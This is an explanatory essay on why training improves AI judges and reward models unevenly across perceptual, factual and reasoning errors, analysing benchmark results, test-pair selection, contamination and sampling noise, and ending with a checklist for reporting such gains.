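# Why training improves AI judges unevenly across perceptual, factual and reasoning errors

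## What an AI judge does and what kinds of error it must catch

An AI judge is a model that scores, compares or criticises the output of another model. Most are language models, or vision-language models that take images as well as text. Developers use them because models now produce far more than people can read, and ordinary programs can check only part of it. A test suite can show whether code runs correctly, but not whether an explanation of a diagram is sound. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* places model-based graders between code-based checks, which are fast and cheap but reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form, and human graders, who set the standard but are slow and expensive. A model's verdicts vary from run to run, however, and someone has to calibrate them against human ones. Developers also train models to judge, and the training tends to help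 more with some kinds of mistake than with others.

### Uses and forms

Some judges rank models. Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has a panel of judges compare finished knowledge-work tasks in pairs and converts the results into chess-style Elo ratings. Other judges filter training data. A developer samples many answers to each prompt and trains on the ones the judge prefers. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists this use among the main reasons to build good image judges.

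A reward model is a judge whose score trains another model or selects among its outputs. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Developers copy a language model and train the copy to output a score, using pairs of answers that people have compared. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model (the policy) so that its answers score higher. A blind spot does more harm here than in a ranking, because if the judge cannot detect a certain kind of mistake, its score does not train the policy to stop making it.

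Judges also evaluate agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its observations, reasoning and actions on one task. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges on agents' work, a judge writes a short critique of each step using only the information the agent had at that moment, as it would have to when monitoring a live system.

The verdict can be a number, a choice between two answers or a written critique. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) prompts the judge to act as a sceptical auditor of an agent's trajectory and answer with one word, SUCCESS or FAIL. The score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to those two words. Live monitoring generally needs a judge like this one, which can score a response on its own, because there is no second response to compare it with. *Counterfactual Pairwise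 Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes such a judge, which gates each step as it arrives, though its training also includes comparisons between two responses. A judge that only checks whether an answer, a step or a proof is correct is usually called a verifier.

A judge that scores answers can also choose between them by picking the one with the higher score. Lambert and colleagues give the standard formula for the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. If answer 1 scores one point higher, the probability is 73%. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so a reward model can rank two bad answers correctly even if its scores don't indicate how bad they both are. A written critique at least identifies the mistake, which helps people check the verdict.

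Whether a judge scores single answers or compares two affects which errors it catches. Li and colleagues tested two trained versions of one image judge, one of each kind. The scoring version was 9.1 percentage points more accurate on pairs decided by a hallucination, here meaning a description of something not in the image. The comparing version did better on reasoning, at 60.0%.

### Three mistakes about one chart

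In a hypothetical example, three models see a bar chart of the yearly change in foreign visitors to Iceland. Its two bars show a rise of 60% for 2022 and a fall of 50% for 2023 (the figures are invented). The question gives the number of visitors in 2021 as 400,000 and asks whether Iceland had more visitors in 2023 than it has inhabitants. The right answer is no, because visitors rose from 400,000 to 640,000 and then fell to 320,000, and Iceland has roughly 390,000 inhabitants. All three models answer yes.

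One of them misreads the bar for 2023 as a fall of 30%, then correctly calculates 448,000 visitors from that figure. The misreading is a perception error, a statement that contradicts what the image, video or screen shows. To catch it, a judge has to find the bar, read its height against the axis and compare that with the number in the answer. The judge doesn't need to know anything about Iceland or finish the calculation.

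Another model reads both bars correctly and gets to 320,000, but puts the population at 250,000. This is a factual error, meaning a false statement about the world. A judge can check the population against a source or, without one, from memory, but not by looking harder at the chart. If it has no source and doesn't remember the right figure, it has nothing to compare the claim with.

The remaining answer has the correct bar values in its first step and the correct population in its second. The third step subtracts 50 from 60 to get an overall rise of 10%, and so 440,000 visitors. The fourth step compares 440,000 with 390,000, and the final answer is yes. The third step is a reasoning error because it does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. The judge cannot check 440,000 against the chart, which does not show the number of visitors. It has to notice that the 50% fall applies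 to the larger 2022 number, which in practice means redoing the calculation as 400,000 × 1.6 × 0.5.

Judging answers about charts is an actual use of these models, and results differ widely. Laskar, Islam and Mahbub (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tried 13 open vision-language models as judges of chart answers. The best agreed with the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 about 80% of the time, and some agreed less than 10% of the time. (Agreement with GPT-4 is of course only a stand-in for being right.)

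The three error types are harder to separate outside a made-up example. The figure of 448,000 is wrong even though the arithmetic behind it is sound, so it is unclear which type of error it is. *Seeing with You* (2026) explicitly classifies the whole answer as a perception error if a misreading causes the later mistakes, even if the reasoning also fails. *Lost in Perception* (2026) distinguishes identifying what a diagram shows from deriving something from it, and also counts a wrong quantity that results from a misreading as a perception error.

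The subtracted percentages are harder to classify. *Seeing with You* counts calculation mistakes as reasoning errors, while *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts misused mathematical formulas as knowledge errors, so the same third step could be put in either category depending on who labels it. *MMErroR* consists of written chains of reasoning about images, each with one error that a model deliberately inserted. Experts discarded every chain that was incoherent, mislabelled or had an error that could plausibly belong to more than one type, which left 3,148 of about 10,000. A later quality check reduced these to 1,997. The categories are therefore clean partly because the mixed cases were removed. Even on the remaining chains, the best of 12 models named the type of error correctly in only 66.65% of cases, against about 90% for the stronger human experts.

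A more practical way to separate the types is to supply the missing information and see whether the mistake goes away. *ChemExplain* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about chemical structures. Supplying the visible features and the relevant chemistry corrected most of the perception errors and knowledge gaps, but mistakes in deciding which feature was mainly responsible for an effect largely persisted. In the Iceland case, a note with the correct bar heights and population would fix two of the answers but not the one with the subtracted percentages, because that model already had both figures.

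### Measuring a judge

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the judge picks the one labelled better. One pair might be the correct Iceland answer and one of the wrong ones, with other pairs drawn from many other questions. Guessing gives 50%.

Judges can score far below 50%. On VL-RewardBench, the small model Qwen2-VL-7B picked the better answer in only 19.1% of the hallucination pairs. Li and colleagues had built that part of the test from pairs that a group of small models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, consistently got wrong. On pairs they drew at random, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. A low score can therefore reflect how the pairs were selected as much as the judge's skill.

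Which kind of error a judge improves on most can depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose training raises a judge's accuracy from 30% to 45% on perception errors and from 60% to 75% on reasoning errors. Both gains are 15 percentage points. Relative to the starting accuracy, perception improves more, by 50% compared with 25% for reasoning. But training eliminates a larger share of the earlier wrong verdicts on reasoning, 38% compared with 21% for perception. When a paper reports a gain as a percentage without the two accuracies behind it, readers can't tell whether another measure would reverse the order.

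Pairwise accuracy matters in practice for best-of-N, the method of sampling N answers and keeping the one the judge ranks highest. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from a small vision-language model on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of questions about images. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of correct answers rose from 35.7% to 52.5%, with no change to the model that wrote them. Across six judges, higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench went with larger improvements (correlation above 0.9). Best-of-N cannot help when all eight answers are wrong.

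A solution can also reach the correct final answer despite a bad step. Suppose another Iceland answer overlooks the rise in 2022, halves 400,000 to get 200,000, and concludes no. Under outcome supervision, where the training signal depends only on the final answer, it earns full credit. Process supervision gives a signal for each step and would penalise the one that overlooks the rise. A judge trained to score each step is called a process reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work on mathematical reasoning from 2022 and 2023, and identifies getting reliable labels for the steps as the main difficulty.

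How often a correct answer rests on wrong steps depends heavily on the problem. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked solutions by a dozen open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Models stronger than those of 2024 may do better. But a developer who trains a judge only on final answers, using olympiad-level problems and solutions like these, teaches it that about half the solutions it should approve are ones with faulty reasoning.

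ProcessBench asks a judge for the first wrong step in a solution, or for the verdict that there is none. Later steps do not count, because their status is debatable. The fourth step of the Iceland answer is a perfectly good comparison of two numbers, one of which should not be there. The score is the first-error F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: finding the first wrong step in flawed solutions, and passing flawless ones. Say a judge finds the first error in 40 of 100 flawed solutions and passes 90 of 100 flawless ones. Then

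F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 0.55.

The ordinary average would be 0.65. The harmonic mean stays closer to the weaker of the two accuracies, and a judge that passes everything scores zero. A judge that picks at random among the six possible verdicts on a five-step solution gets an F1 of about 17%, while random guessing in a pairwise comparison gives 50% accuracy. So a pairwise accuracy of 60% and a first-error F1 of 55% do not indicate similar skill.

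The measure is still used, for example in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies it to judges that estimate the probability that each step is correct and flag any step whose probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold flags more steps, including correct ones, so a judge's F1 depends on the threshold its developers choose.

### Level and gain

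A judge's level on an error type is its accuracy there at a given moment, and its gain is the change in that accuracy after training. The two measures can rank error types in opposite orders. Li and colleagues found that image judges went wrong on more than 67% of the pairs that depend on whether an object is present or what it is, but on only 41.8% of the reasoning pairs. Yet counting errors fell by 18.2 percentage points between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, while reasoning errors fell by an average of only 6.0 points across the models they compared. That improvement came from model size, but Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, saw the same reversal in an image judge that they trained on its own output.

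The test itself may explain part of the reversal. Unlike the reasoning pairs, the perception pairs in VL-RewardBench went through the filter that kept what small models get wrong. Such filtering lowers the starting accuracy and leaves more room for improvement. The question about trained judges is therefore why training raises accuracy much more on some error types than on others, and how much of that difference would remain if every type started from the same accuracy.

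## Measuring the gain on each error type

Lin and colleagues recorded a judge's accuracy by category after every round of training, so their results show how the gains developed. They started from Llama-3.2-11B, a vision-language model from Meta, and had it produce pairs of better and worse answers to questions about images. They then had the model judge the pairs and trained it on the judgements that picked the better answer. They did this for four rounds.

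The judge was tested on two benchmarks. VL-RewardBench has categories for general instructions, hallucination and reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, safety, general quality and visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about an image. The table gives the judge's pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Round | VL-RewardBench: hallucination | VL-RewardBench: reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench: VQA | Multimodal RewardBench: reasoning |
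|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.4 | 54.9 | 56.5 | 51.7 |
| 1 | 36.2 | 59.6 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 69.3 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 70.1 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 68.9 | 53.1 |

Over the four rounds, hallucination accuracy rose by 21.0 percentage points and VQA accuracy by 12.4. Reasoning accuracy rose by 4.7 points on one benchmark and 1.4 on the other. Accuracy on knowledge, the category closest to factual errors, rose by 5.0 points, from 50.6% to 55.6%.

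The percentages in the paper understate this contrast. The hallucination gain is given as 40.9%, which is 21.0 divided by the final score of 51.4. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 69%. The same error makes a 22% gain on VQA appear as 18.0%. For reasoning, the paper does divide by the starting score and gets 8.6%, so the relative gain on hallucination is about eight times the gain on reasoning. Training also eliminated a larger share of earlier mistakes on hallucination (30%) than on reasoning (10%).

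The contrast depends a lot on when training stops, however. After one round, accuracy had risen by 5.8 points on hallucination and 4.7 on reasoning, which is nearly the same. Hallucination accuracy then jumped in round two, fell by 10.3 points in round three and recovered in round four, although the paper describes the hallucination gains as monotonic. Stopping after round three would have given gains of 12.2 points on hallucination and 6.3 on reasoning, a ratio of about two to one instead of more than four to one.

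Some judgements that depend heavily on perception, such as checking a caption against an image, didn't improve at all. Within the general category of Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy at picking the correct answer rose from 54% to 64% on one source, VisitBench, but fell from 58% to 52% on NoCaps, a set of image captions. Lin and colleagues suspect that the images in NoCaps are more varied than those the judge trained on. A large gain on hallucination in one benchmark therefore does not guarantee a gain on other images.

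### The same comparison for other judges

Other groups have trained judges on preference data, meaning pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Three of these judges started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The judge in *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer a score. The judge in *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), trained with reinforcement learning, writes out a comparison before it chooses. Proxy-GRM, from *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), first writes its own criteria, and in some versions a second model (the proxy) tests those criteria during training. Both R1-Reward and Proxy-GRM were first trained to imitate a stronger model's judgements in a supervised stage.

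The table adds two versions of UnifiedReward, another trained judge, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o. All scores are accuracies in percent on VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | Hallucination | Reasoning | General and hallucination together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 42.0 | 63.0 | 43 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 80.0 | 61.0 | 77 |
| R1-Reward, supervised stage only | 72.3 | 60.0 | 66 |
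| R1-Reward | 85.7 | 64.8 | 74 |
| Proxy-GRM, supervised stage only | 87.5 | 62.8 | 72 |
| Proxy-GRM, reinforcement learning without a proxy | 92.4 | 59.3 | 77 |
| Proxy-GRM, reinforcement learning with a proxy | 93.1 | 60.3 | 80 |
| UnifiedReward, supervised version | 78.4 | 60.5 | 68 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.7 | 66.0 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 70.5 | 64 |

The last column combines the hallucination and general pairs because these groups did not all sort them the same way. Li and colleagues count 749 pairs as hallucination and 183 as general. The percentages for R1-Reward and Proxy-GRM are only possible if their developers counted 448 as hallucination and a little over 480 as general. For example, Proxy-GRM's best hallucination score, 93.08%, is 417 of 448. The scores of 85.7% and 92.4% therefore can't be compared directly with the starting model's 42.0%. The combined accuracy can be calculated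 from each judge's overall and reasoning scores. The combined category still mostly tests perception, since Li and colleagues tagged 844 of its 932 pairs with errors such as a missing object, a wrong attribute or a wrong count.

Measured this way, the three judges that started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 31 to 37 points on the merged pairs during training, while their reasoning scores stayed within four points of the starting model's 63.0%. Wang and colleagues ran the starting model themselves, so a few points may be due to differences in prompts. A shortage of reasoning examples does not seem to explain the uneven gains, at least for Skywork-VL Reward. Its developers collected about 50,000 human comparisons of answers to math and science problems, but its reasoning accuracy still went from 63.0% to 61.0%.

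Reinforcement learning probably had little effect on reasoning accuracy in Proxy-GRM. When the judge was trained without a proxy, its reasoning accuracy fell from 62.8% to 59.3%, while its hallucination accuracy rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. Qiu and colleagues also trained eight versions with different proxies, which scored between 60.3% and 65.6% on reasoning. The average over all nine versions is 62.3%, so the drop to 59.3% is probably chance variation rather than a trade-off for better hallucination accuracy.

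In R1-Reward, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 13.4 points on hallucination and 4.8 points on reasoning over the supervised stage. The gains are closer in the merged column, at 8 points on hallucination and 5 on reasoning.

UnifiedReward-Think, the version that reasons before giving a verdict, appears to break the pattern when only hallucination and reasoning are compared. It scores 5.7 points lower than the supervised version on hallucination and 5.5 points higher on reasoning. But its general score is 17.5 points higher, so its merged accuracy is still up by about 8 points. Repeated voting is a clearer exception. When Zhang and colleagues took the majority of 15 verdicts from R1-Reward, its score rose by 8.9 points on reasoning and only 3.4 on hallucination.

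Model size has a similar effect to training. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 scored 18.9 points higher than the 11-billion one on hallucination and 5.1 points higher on reasoning. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini by 33.1 and 12.3 points. The larger version of Molmo, an open model family, scored 10.5 points higher than the smaller one on hallucination but 1.3 points lower on reasoning.

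The two trained judges in Li and colleagues' tests, one that scores answers and one that compares them, both started from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Critic training, in which a model learns to criticise answers, raised accuracy by 14.7 points in the scoring version and 9.2 in the comparing one. The comparing version's 60.0% on reasoning is not far above the untrained model's 57.1%, so most of its gain must have come from the other categories. (The two reasoning figures cover slightly different sets of pairs.)

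Larger models show the imbalance without being trained to judge, so that training can't be the only cause. Part of the imbalance may come from the pairs themselves.

### How the test pairs were selected

Li and colleagues built the general and hallucination categories from existing preference datasets. They had four small models judge each pair three times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and took each model's majority verdict. They kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. Human annotators then discarded pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, which left 932.

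The 318 reasoning pairs come from answers that three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gave to questions from MMMU-Pro and from MathVerse, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. The two answers in each pair are nearly equal in length. GPT-4o drafted a label for each pair, and people checked the labels by hand. Small models didn't have to fail on a pair for it to be included.

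As a result, small judges start far below chance (50%) on hallucination and slightly above it on reasoning, even if they took no part in the selection. On hallucination, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.5% and Mistral's Pixtral-12B scored 25.9%. These models usually prefer the wrong answer on such pairs, perhaps because it is more detailed or sounds more natural.

A judge that scores below chance can improve a lot without getting better at perception, just by favoring the wrong answer less often. Random guessing would have raised hallucination accuracy for Lin and colleagues' untrained judge from 30.4% to 50%, a gain of 19.6 points. Four rounds of training raised it by 21.0 points to 51.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

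The trained judge may still have some skill at spotting hallucinations. These pairs were chosen because models get them wrong, and it may do much better on ordinary ones, as Google's Gemini models did when Li and colleagues tried a random sample. But we can't tell from the gain alone whether the judge learned to check the image or merely lost a bad habit.

The same objection is weaker for the judges that started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Losing a wrong preference would raise their accuracy on the merged pairs only from 43% to 50%, which is chance. They ended between 74% and 80%, so the objection leaves at least 24 points of the gain unexplained. Their reasoning scores hardly changed.

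On Multimodal RewardBench, Lin and colleagues' judge started slightly above chance on both VQA (56.5%) and reasoning (51.7%), so it had no strong wrong preference to lose in either category. It then gained 12.4 points on VQA and 1.4 on reasoning. Of the comparisons so far, this one has the closest to equal starting accuracy in the two categories, and the gains are still uneven.

Factors that have little to do with reasoning could make the reasoning pairs harder to improve on. Strong commercial models wrote the wrong answers, and a judge with 7 or 11 billion parameters has to find their mistakes. The labels may also be less reliable. When both answers were correct, annotators preferred the one with more complete and logical steps, which is partly a matter of taste.

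Wrong labels shrink any measured gain. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the judge is equally accurate on those pairs, a true gain of g shows up as (1 − 2e) × g. With 10% wrong labels, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8. To make a true gain of 21 points look like 4.7, about 39% of the reasoning labels would have to be wrong. Even a perfect judge would then score only 61%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 70.1%, so wrong labels can explain some of the imbalance, but not most of it.

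### Sampling noise

The reasoning category is small enough for chance to matter. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after training and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the gain is approximately

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For Lin and colleagues' judge on the 318 reasoning pairs, this is

√(0.549 × 0.451/318 + 0.596 × 0.404/318) ≈ 0.039.

The gain of 0.047 is about 1.2 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 12, so the data are compatible with no improvement and also with a substantial one. For the 749 hallucination pairs, the standard error is

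√(0.304 × 0.696/749 + 0.514 × 0.486/749) ≈ 0.0248,

and the gain of 0.210 is about 8.5 standard errors. With only 448 pairs it would still be 6.5.

To show that two gains differ, one has to test the difference between them, even when one gain is clear and the other is not. After round four, the difference is 16.3 points, with a standard error of √(0.039² + 0.0248²) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points. That is about 3.5 standard errors, so the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. After round three, the difference was 5.9 points, only about 1.3 standard errors.

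The judge was tested on the same pairs before and after training, but these formulas assume the pairs were different. A paired test, which counts how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, would be more informative. A gain of 4.7 points on 318 pairs is a net change of 15 verdicts. If training corrected 30 verdicts and made 15 wrong, the gain would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. If it corrected 85 and made 70 wrong, the gain would be about 1.2 standard errors. Both cases give the same accuracies, so papers should publish the counts.

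The fall in hallucination accuracy between rounds two and three is about four standard errors, too large to come from the choice of test pairs. But another training run with the same method might end several points higher or lower. Adding test pairs would not remove this variation, and its size can't be measured from a single run.

The test procedure also affects the measured gain. Li and colleagues report a hallucination score of 38.4% for the untrained Llama-3.2-11B, while Lin and colleagues report 30.4% for the same model. The difference could come from the prompt, the number of runs or how pairs were sorted into categories. Subtracting Li and colleagues' starting score from Lin and colleagues' final score would give a gain of 13 points instead of 21.

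On Multimodal RewardBench, the reasoning gain of 1.4 points is too small to interpret. Even if all 5,211 pairs in the benchmark were reasoning pairs, the gain would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The VQA gain would reach two standard errors with as few as 120 pairs.

### Training data from the same sources

Judges may also improve on hallucination because they trained on very similar pairs. The hallucination category of VL-RewardBench comes from the public datasets POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. Skywork-VL Reward trained on RLAIF-V, R1-Reward on POVID and RLAIF-V, and Proxy-GRM on RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. R1-Reward also trained on VLFeedback and WildVision, the two sources of the general category. The reasoning pairs have no counterpart in these datasets because Li and colleagues created them for the benchmark.

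A judge may have already seen some of the test pairs in training. Wang et al. and Qiu et al. describe removing duplicates within their training data, but that does not remove pairs that are also in the benchmark. Even if no pair is identical, a judge can benefit from learning what the rejected answers in a dataset tend to look like. For instance, POVID's developers created its rejected answers by adding mistakes to correct image descriptions. Such editing can leave traces in the wording that a judge could detect without looking at the image.

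Skywork-VL Reward froze the image encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numerical features, and trained only the parts that process those features and the text. Hallucination accuracy still rose by 38 points. The judge may have learned to use visual information it had previously ignored, or it may have learned to rely on the text. Running the judge without the images would be a simple test. If its accuracy on hallucination stayed far above 50%, it would be recognizing many of the bad answers by how they are written rather than by checking them against the image.

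Lin and colleagues' judge is less exposed to this problem because it wrote its own answer pairs, but its accuracy on hallucinations ended at chance.

In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the worry about shared pairs. Before training their M-Judger models, they removed questions that also appear in the benchmarks, including those from POVID and RLAIF-V. Supervised training on about 142,000 public pairs still raised the overall VL-RewardBench accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.9% to 77.2%, and that of LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model, from 39.9% to 72.6%.

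They give only overall scores on VL-RewardBench, but the second result is large enough to allow an inference about the categories. Reasoning makes up about a quarter of the benchmark. Even if the older model's reasoning accuracy had risen by 40 points, its accuracy on the remaining pairs would have had to rise by about 30 to produce the overall gain. Judges can clearly improve a great deal on the non-reasoning pairs without training on the same questions.

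It is harder to rule out that the judges learn the style of the datasets. After the removal, about 30,700 of the training pairs, more than a fifth, still came from POVID and RLAIF-V. A stricter test would exclude both sources entirely.

Chen and colleagues' results on Multimodal RewardBench suggest that the gain is partly specific to VL-RewardBench. They excluded Multimodal RewardBench's safety category because the correct choice there was always "Unclear". On the rest, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.7% before training and 65.4% after, although the same training added 13 points on VL-RewardBench. The older LLaVA model gained 5.3 points, compared with 32.6 on VL-RewardBench. If training had made these judges much better at checking images in general, more of the improvement would probably have carried over to Multimodal RewardBench.

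### High scores in mathematics and coding

Multimodal RewardBench also provides the strongest evidence that training noticeably improves judgments of reasoning. R1-Reward scores 83.1% on its mathematics pairs and 79.6% on its coding pairs, not far below its 86.5% on VQA. Proxy-GRM scores 82.0% and 78.7% on the same two sets after its supervised stage alone.

The category scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be the right baseline for both judges. The closest substitute in Zhang and colleagues' published results is InternVL3-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, which scores 65.1% on mathematics, 56.6% on coding and 82.3% on VQA. R1-Reward scores 18.0, 23.0 and 4.2 points higher, respectively. These differences between two models don't measure gains from training, but their pattern is the opposite of the one on VL-RewardBench.

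The lead on VQA is small because an untrained model already scores 82.3% and has little room to improve. No judge in the comparison scores above 87.2%, which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both reach. On VL-RewardBench, by contrast, the filter leaves a lot of room to improve on hallucination.

The high mathematics and coding scores are harder to explain, because the subject of the training data doesn't seem to account for them. More than half of R1-Reward's 200,000 training pairs come from MM-RLHF, a human-labelled preference dataset, and the rest come from the general and hallucination datasets already mentioned. None of these is specifically about coding. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, included about 15,000 coding pairs and 37,000 reasoning pairs. They report that their 8-billion-parameter judges stayed near 65.5% with the safety category excluded from the score, compared with 80.1% for R1-Reward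 on the same categories.

R1-Reward and Proxy-GRM write an analysis before choosing, while M-Judger gives its verdict directly. When a problem has a definite answer, writing an analysis lets a judge solve the problem itself and then look for the matching answer. This may be part of the cause, but UnifiedReward-Think also reasons first and scores only 62.0% in the same comparison.

Overlap with the training data could also explain the high scores. Zhang and colleagues say the overlap is minimal, noting that the benchmark draws on more than ten existing benchmarks, but they do not test what produces the scores.

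The gap could also come from how each group ran the benchmark. The VL-RewardBench score that Chen and colleagues list for R1-Reward matches the original paper to two decimal places, so they probably copied it. If they did the same for Multimodal RewardBench, then 80.1% and 65.5% come from different prompts and perhaps from different ways of reading the verdicts. Running Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-Reward and M-Judger with the same procedure and reporting scores for each category would settle this with fairly little effort.

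The cause is still unknown, and the scores may not reflect a general ability to judge reasoning. On M-JudgeBench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, R1-Reward preferred a chain of thought with the right answer to one with a wrong answer only 52% of the time, much less often than its mathematics score of 83.1% would suggest.

### A checklist for reporting gains

A paper or internal report on a trained judge should make it possible to check the following:

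- For each error type, the accuracy before and after training, using the same prompt, the same number of runs and the same method of shuffling answers. Percentage gains can be added, as long as the report states what they divide by.
- The number of test pairs of each type, and how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
- The difference between the gains on two error types, with its own standard error, if the report says that one type improved more.
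- How the developers of the test selected the pairs, and which models had to fail on them. If they filtered one type, the judge should also take a test of unfiltered pairs of every type.
- Which datasets supplied both training and test pairs. Removing identical questions is a minimum, and it is better to repeat the training without those datasets.
- For perception errors, the judge's accuracy when it cannot see the image.
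- Results from several training runs, or at least from every saved version of the judge, so that readers can see whether the gain depends on where training stopped.
- Scores by error type on a second benchmark with different sources.

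## Checking whether text-only judges show the same pattern

A text-only judge sees no image, so perception errors don't arise. The nearest equivalent is a mistake the judge can find by comparing the answer with the prompt, such as ignoring an instruction or answering a different question. If judges improve fastest on whatever they can check against their input, text judges should gain most on these mistakes, less on facts they have to remember, and least on mathematics, code and logic. Four benchmarks allow a rough test of this prediction.

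### How the benchmarks build their pairs

Lambert and colleagues divided RewardBench into four categories: chat, chat hard, safety and reasoning. The reasoning category has 447 mathematics pairs, each with a human-written reference solution and a wrong solution from a model. It also has 984 coding pairs, each with a correct program and a buggy one that often differ by only a token or two. Mathematics and code count equally toward the category's score. In about half of the chat hard pairs, the worse answer responds to a slightly different request.

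In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove differences in style between the answers in each pair. GPT-4o wrote both answers in nearly every category, but an uncensored model wrote the harmful ones. The mathematics and code pairs are right and wrong attempts at the same problem, while the chat pairs contain factual errors that GPT-4o added on purpose. Each answer has a short, a detailed and a formatted version. "Hard accuracy" is measured only on comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

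For JudgeBench, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sampled several GPT-4o answers to each difficult question and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). A judge that compares answers evaluates each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict, so guessing independently each time gives 25%. A reward model, which scores each answer separately, would get 50% by guessing.

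*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has one right and three wrong answers per prompt in most categories, where random guessing is right 25% of the time. In the factuality category, some wrong answers occurred naturally, and others came from a model told to make subtle errors. Two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate. The precise instruction following category adds a constraint that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". People verified every mathematics item.

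### The early rise on RewardBench

The first RewardBench seems to contradict the expected ordering, because reasoning was one of the first categories that judges nearly solved. In Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results, three reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 86.4%, 94.7% and 97.3% on reasoning, but 65.1%, 65.8% and 76.8% on the Chat Hard category. The best of them, ArmoRM, had almost no room left to improve on reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model released in 2025, scored only 0.1 percentage points higher, at 97.4%.

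Surface cues probably explain part of the mathematics score. The correct solutions are human-written and tend to be shorter and skip steps, so a judge could often pick them without following the argument. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced RewardMATH, where a judge must rank one correct solution above nine wrong ones. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution, so all ten are machine-written. *AceMath* (2024) reports that most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, while the best score more than 95% on the RewardBench version.

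Some of that drop comes from having nine wrong solutions instead of one. Suppose a judge prefers the right solution to each wrong one with probability p. If the nine comparisons were independent, the judge would rank the right solution first with probability p⁹, which is 63% for p = 0.95. In practice the comparisons tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the probability higher. A score of 30% therefore implies a pairwise accuracy of at most about 87%, so the number of alternatives can't explain the whole drop.

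The judges' ranking changes too. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was near the top on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scored below the model that ranked last on RewardBench. Kim and colleagues also trained policies against the judges. The judges' RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with how well those policies did, while their RewardBench mathematics scores had almost no correlation with it.

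Style can't explain the coding half, where the two programs are nearly identical. Because the halves count equally, ArmoRM's 97.3% means that it chose the correct program at least 94.6% of the time. But this skill doesn't seem to extend to bugs that models produce themselves. Tan and colleagues tested five of the top reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard on JudgeBench, where the wrong programs are GPT-4o's own failed attempts. Four of them scored exactly 50% on coding and the fifth scored 54.8%. (With 42 pairs, that is a difference of two.)

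Tan and colleagues also suspect contamination, because many developers train reward models on PRM800K, the source of the RewardBench mathematics pairs. The style cues, the possible overlap between training data and benchmark, and the failure on natural bugs make the early rise poor evidence that judges learned to assess reasoning.

### Category scores since 2024

RM-Bench found a very different pattern in the same year. Its top reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model's scores fell to 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, well below chance.

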